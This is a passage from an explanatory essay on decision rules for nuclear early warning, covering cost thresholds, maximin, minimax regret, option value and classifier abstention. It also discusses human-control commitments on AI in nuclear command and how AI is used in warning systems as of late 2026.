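The rule can assign zero harm to a correct choice, even when the country is under nuclear attack, because only the difference that the choice makes matters. Launching does not stop warheads already in flight, so *M* is the additional harm from not launching in time, such as the loss of missiles in their silos. *F* is the harm of a nuclear war that nobody else had started. For a country whose submarines would survive an attack, *F* could well be 1,000 times *M*.

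In the earlier example, officers who could not agree on a prior were left with a probability of attack between 1 and 91 per cent. With invented cost ratios, the rule gives them the following advice:

| Action | *F* compared with *M* | Threshold | Advice for a range of 1 to 91 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone another command post | one thousandth | 0.1 per cent | Act |
| Send bomber crews to their aircraft | equal | 50 per cent | No answer |
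| Launch missiles | 1,000 times | 99.9 per cent | Do not act |

The officers can therefore agree to telephone and not to launch while disagreeing about the probability. The range leaves the choice open only if *F* is between about a hundredth of *M* and ten times *M*.

Earthquake warning has a much lower threshold. Stopping a train unnecessarily delays its passengers by a few minutes, whereas failing to stop it may kill them. If *M* is 50 times *F*, the driver should brake at any probability above about 2 per cent, and most of the stops may be unnecessary.

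Sensors cannot measure how much worse one mistake would be than the other. People have to judge that, including how much weight to give deaths in the other country. Two governments with the same data and probabilities could therefore set different thresholds for acting.

### Rules for an unknown probability

Some decision rules do without probabilities. The statistician Abraham Wald developed maximin, which selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose a nuclear war costs 1,000 units, and a country that waits during a real attack loses one further unit:

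| | Attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wait | 1,001 | 0 |

The worst result of launching is a loss of 1,000 units and the worst result of waiting is a loss of 1,001, so maximin recommends launching, even if the chance of an attack is one in a billion. The objection is that under maximin, a one-unit difference between two catastrophes outweighs the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether.

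Leonard Savage proposed comparing regrets instead. An option's regret is how much worse its outcome is than the best available outcome in the same situation. Launching has a regret of 0 if there is an attack and 1,000 if there is none. Waiting has a regret of 1 if there is an attack and 0 if there is none. The minimax regret rule is to choose the option with the smallest maximum regret, which here is waiting.

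This is more sensible, but the answer can depend on an option that nobody would choose. Suppose an officer is deciding whether to disperse her bombers, and the table includes only costs that her choice can affect:

| | Attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 13 | 0 |
| Disperse the bombers | 5 | 10 |
| Launch | 0 | 100 |

If launching is not on the list, waiting has a maximum regret of 8 and dispersing has a maximum regret of 10, so she should wait. Adding launching to the list raises the maximum regret of waiting to 13, because launching would have resulted in no loss in a real attack. She should now disperse the bombers, even though launching has a maximum regret of 100 and is ruled out.

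Other rules use the whole set of probabilities. Gamma-maximin calculates the expected cost of each option under every probability in the set and selects the option whose highest expected cost is lowest. If *F* and *M* are both 100, the highest expected cost is 99 for acting (at a probability of 1 per cent) and 91 for waiting (at 91 per cent), so the rule favours waiting. But the result depends on the two ends of the range, which are hard to justify. If the officers raised their highest prior from one in 1,000 to one in 50, the highest expected cost of waiting would rise to 99.5, and the rule would favour acting.

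Isaac Levi's rule permits any option that is best under at least one probability in the set. In the same example, it permits both acting and waiting. This accurately reflects the officers' evidence, but they need a further rule to choose between the two.

When *F* is 1,000 times *M*, the officers should not launch under either of these rules or the cost threshold. Only maximin leads to a launch, because it does not account for how improbable the attack may be.

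### The value of waiting

An officer who waits can still launch later, as long as her missiles and communications survive, but she cannot recall a ballistic missile once she has launched it. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value", and one can calculate it in simple cases.

Suppose an alarm has left an officer at 50 per cent, and *F* and *M* are both 100. Whatever she does now has an expected cost of 50. If she waits for the radar described earlier, which shows 95 per cent of real attacks and is empty 99 per cent of the time when there is none, she can follow its result. Her expected cost is then:

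0.5 × 0.05 × 100 + 0.5 × 0.01 × 100 = 3

Acting late may be less effective, but waiting is still better unless the delay removes about 99 per cent of the benefit of acting in a real attack.

New information has this value only if it could change the decision. If *F* is 1,000 times *M* and the probability of an attack is 91 per cent, confirmation from this radar would raise the odds from about 10 to 1 to about 940 to 1. The threshold for launching is 1,000 to 1, so the officer should not launch, whatever the radar shows. She might still want the result to decide whether to move the head of government to safety.

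Intermediate steps can be harder to reverse than they look. *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control* (Sankaran, 2019) gives the example of Leonard Perroots, an American air force general. During the NATO exercise Able Archer in 1983, parts of the Soviet armed forces moved to an unusual level of alert, and Perroots recommended that the United States not raise its own readiness in response. An American advisory board later called this "a fortuitous, if ill-informed, decision", since he did not know how worried the Soviet leaders were. He could have cancelled a higher alert the next day, but Soviet officers who suspected that the exercise was cover for an attack might already have taken the alert as confirmation.

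### When a classifier should abstain

A classifier can also leave a case undecided and pass it to a person. The computer scientist C. K. Chow worked out in the 1950s and 1970 when this is worthwhile. If every error costs *E* and every abstention costs *R*, the program should answer only if

probability of its most likely answer > 1 − *R* ÷ *E*

For example, if the loss is 100 for an error and 5 for an abstention, the program should answer only when its answer has at least a 95 per cent probability of being correct. In the earlier example of overlapping readings from plumes and background, a program that always answered was wrong in 16 per cent of cases. With Chow's rule, it would abstain in two thirds of cases and be wrong in about 2 per cent of the rest. The average loss per case would fall from 16 to about 4.

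False alarms and misses usually have different costs, and the rule then has two thresholds:

- report an attack if *p* is above 1 − *R* ÷ *F*
- report no attack if *p* is below *R* ÷ *M*
- abstain if *p* is in between

Zadeh's rule for borderline cases also had two thresholds, but here the thresholds follow from how bad each outcome would be. They work well only if the program's probabilities are accurate, because a program that gives 99 per cent probability to a wrong answer will not abstain.

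The loss from abstaining, *R*, depends on what happens to the case afterwards. If an analyst has an hour and a second source, *R* may be small. If a Patriot crew has one minute and only the data the computer has already used, *R* may be almost as large as *E*, the loss from an error. With two possible answers and equal losses for either error, a program should never abstain once *R* exceeds half of *E*, because guessing would lead to a smaller loss on average.

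The display also has to distinguish abstention from a report of no attack. If both leave the screen blank, an officer may think the program has ruled out a threat that it could not classify. A useful message would include the reason for abstaining, because the officer needs to respond differently to a missing radar report than to two sensors that disagree.

### Losing the ability to respond

Advocates of launch on warning can object that waiting is also a decision. Sankaran puts a nuclear missile's flight time at 8 to 35 minutes, depending on its trajectory. If the warheads arrive before the radar data can help, an officer who waits may lose the missiles, communications or leaders needed to respond.

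The objection is correct, and *M* already includes this loss. In the example where *F* and *M* are equal, waiting has no advantage if the delay makes later action useless, because its expected loss rises to 50.5, slightly more than that of acting at once. But if *F* is 1,000 times *M*, the officer should still hold fire, since even losing the chance to launch is far less harmful than starting a war by mistake. The objection therefore matters most for a government that would lose nearly all its nuclear forces in a first strike and believes that only the threat of retaliation protects it.

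Such a government can reduce *M* before any crisis, for instance by putting missiles on submarines or protecting its communications. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes another method the Soviet Union tried, a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, that monitored for a nuclear attack on Soviet territory. If it could not reach the top leadership, it would automatically pass launch authority to a lower-ranking official who operated it. In principle, leaders with such a system have less reason to launch on an uncertain alarm, because retaliation no longer depends on their survival. However, Perimeter would have had to infer from missing messages that the leaders were dead, and a broken cable could also stop messages, so the system moved the risk of a false inference to a later stage.

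Perimeter left the last step to a person. Schwartz and Horowitz worry that a state might automate that step too, to make its threats more believable. They asked British members of parliament and the public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear attack on countries that came to its aid. Respondents found the threat more credible, and were more willing to back down, when a machine would carry it out. The survey cannot show what a government would do in a real crisis, but it identifies a motive for automation that better sensors would not remove, because the threat works by removing the leader's chance to reconsider.

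### Confirmation by two kinds of sensor

The American warning system waits for better evidence by using what its planners call dual phenomenology, in which ground radars track a missile independently of the infrared satellites. According to Sankaran, NORAD assesses both sets of data together with intelligence about the political situation and passes its assessment up the chain of command.

Using two physically different sensors helps because the same thing seldom causes a false alarm in both. Sunlight on a high cloud can look like a missile's plume to an infrared detector, but it does not produce a missile's radar echo. In 1960 the moon returned radar pulses, but it emitted no hot exhaust for an infrared detector to pick up. This protection is weaker if both sensors send data through the same computer, where a single error can affect both.

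Confirmation may not be enough to justify the most drastic action. In the earlier example, the probability was between 1 and 91 per cent after one alarm, and between 99 and almost 100 per cent after a second independent alarm. If *F* is 1,000 times *M*, the threshold for launching is 99.9 per cent, which is above the first range but inside the second. The officers' disagreement about the prior therefore affects the decision to launch after two alarms, although it did not after one.

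The physicist Richard Garwin, whom Sankaran quotes, wrote that the system reduces the decision-maker's role "simply to endorse the claim of the sensors and the communication systems". A president who learns that two systems agree has only a few minutes to decide and little basis for disagreeing with them.

### De-alerting and fail-safe reviews

Governments can gain more time to confirm a warning by relying less on launch on warning. Sankaran quotes the American strategist Fred Iklé, who said that anyone promising a totally reliable and safe version of it was a fool. One alternative is de-alerting, which lengthens the preparations needed for a launch, for example by storing warheads away from their missiles. Since 1998, India has promoted a UN resolution that calls attention to the danger of keeping nuclear weapons on high alert, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop"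 AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

De-alerting has its own risk. In a crisis, two states might hurry to return their forces to readiness, and each could take the other's preparations as a sign of attack. De-alerting works best if forces can survive without returning to high alert and each side can verify what the other has done.

Governments can also look for faults before an alarm occurs, through fail-safe reviews. These are comprehensive, independent and periodic examinations of whether nuclear and related systems are protected against accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Isabelle Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative argues in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that AI undermines assumptions behind earlier reviews, including that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. Her organisation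 campaigns for such reviews, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the point about testing is well founded. Reviewers might find that two supposedly separate warnings share a computer, or that a display doesn't show when a sensor has failed. They can still overlook a cause of failure that nobody has thought of.

### What "human control" covers

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). Chatham House describes it as an agreement to keep AI out of launch decisions. That description goes further than the statement,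 which would allow a president to follow a program's advice.

The United States made a broader commitment in its 2022 review of nuclear policy than the one it agreed with China in 2024. It promised that a person would take part in every step critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The 2024 commitment omits "informing", which covers the stages at which people and programs interpret an alarm. If a program classified the signal, estimated the probability of an attack and recommended a launch, which a president then approved, both governments could claim to have kept the 2024 commitment.

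Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control at the White House, makes a similar distinction in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. He calls the joint statement much simpler and less expansive than the American one and would not call it an agreement, though he thinks it shows a shared intention. His former colleague Chris McGuire objects to demands for "no AI" anywhere in nuclear command systems. He expects AI to be very useful in early warning and wants to exclude it only from the decision to use the weapons. That separation is clear in principle, but less so in practice if the president knows only what the software has selected for him.

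The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) goes further by calling for human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish how they will put this into practice. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that every nuclear-weapon state abstained or voted against it. The United States and Russia had both opposed it in committee (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). Several nuclear-weapon states nevertheless accept some form of human control. India told a UN meeting in October 2026 that humans should take the decision to use nuclear weapons.

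Donald Trump and Xi discussed military AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision AI makes, and that AI should have no autonomy over "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the less specific Chinese account, Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Neither side has explained how the understanding will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). On the same day, the two leaders and Vladimir Putin promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date for it, according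 to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

"Major" and "involved" are vague, since even an officer who approves a recommendation after 20 seconds is involved in some sense. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has proposed a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the US and China don't use the same words for different degrees of machine autonomy. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports his proposal, along with one for a hotline for military incidents involving AI. Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) also calls for agreements that turn the principle into operational safeguards. One testable safeguard might be to require that every launch recommendation sent to a president list the sensors that have not confirmed the attack.

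### AI in nuclear warning at the end of 2026

According to Agahi's *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026), American early-warning systems detect and track possible launches automatically, but human operators interpret the data and assess the threat. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to reject false missile tracks. In September 2026 a Pentagon unit announced plans for technology to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. Agahi does not establish that either program is in use for nuclear warning.

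In June 2026, nuclear operations were "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office work in the Pentagon's use of AI, according to Scharre and Depp's *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), although work continued on AI for the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems. Williams sees AI entering nuclear decisions less directly, through programs for intelligence analysis, targeting and decision support that also influence how leaders interpret a warning.

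Much less is public about other countries. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute saw signs in February 2026 that China and the United States were integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems. None of these accounts describes a program with authority to declare an attack real or to launch. But Vaddi calls the military use of AI a well-kept secret, so the lack of public reports is only weak evidence that no such program exists.

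### Whether AI gives leaders more time

Chatham House argues that AI in early warning could reduce the danger of war, because faster analysis would give leaders more time to decide and to calm a crisis. Agahi adds that a program could compare a signal with the infrared signatures of known missiles, or detect that a sensor is behaving abnormally. Learning early that a sensor is faulty saves an officer the time of wondering about it.

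Sankaran thinks future AI may bring only small gains in speed, since the existing system is already highly automated. Radar also cannot detect a missile until it rises above the radar horizon, however fast the software is. If a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and computers use one of them, a program that worked instantly would give leaders one extra minute. It could save more time if people currently spend several minutes comparing reports by hand.

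Sankaran would rather use AI to argue that an alarm is false, and suggests training it on past false alarms. Such a second opinion would help an officer who sees only evidence for an attack. But a program that learned only from false alarms could get a perfect score by calling every alarm false. AI would be more useful if it searched for specific harmless causes, such as sunlight, a running test or a failed chip, and reported which ones it had been able to check.

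Others expect AI to shorten deliberation. The UN General Assembly expressed concern about "shortened action and response windows", and Williams asks what human control means if leaders need AI just to keep up. One side may also lose the time it saves if its adversary uses AI to move faster, or if its own planners treat quicker warning as a reason to demand quicker decisions. A government could prevent its planners from doing this by setting a minimum time for deliberation, but it would have less control over how fast its adversary moves.

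The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* warns that programs that predict an attack before any missile has left the ground could encourage pre-emptive strikes, a use of predictions that military planners call "left of launch". It reports that software from the company Rhombus Power made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 were accurate. That is 78 per cent, but overall accuracy is a poor guide to how reliable warnings of rare events are. If a program detected 78 per cent of planned attacks and gave a false warning in 22 per cent of other cases, a warning would raise the probability of an attack from 1 per cent to only about 3.5 per cent. Rhombus officials say their software helped calm a confrontation between India and Pakistan by showing that activity at Pakistani bases was not preparation for nuclear use.

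AI could also make a government more willing to launch even if its own warning system stays the same. John Shanahan, a retired general who directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, considers it especially destabilising if states use AI to find and continuously track one another's nuclear forces. A government that expects to lose its nuclear forces in a first strike has a higher *M*. If *M* rises from a thousandth of *F* to a fifth of it, the threshold for launching falls from 99.9 to 83 per cent. An officer with the higher prior would then be above the threshold on the same evidence, because she puts the probability of attack at 91 per cent after one alarm.
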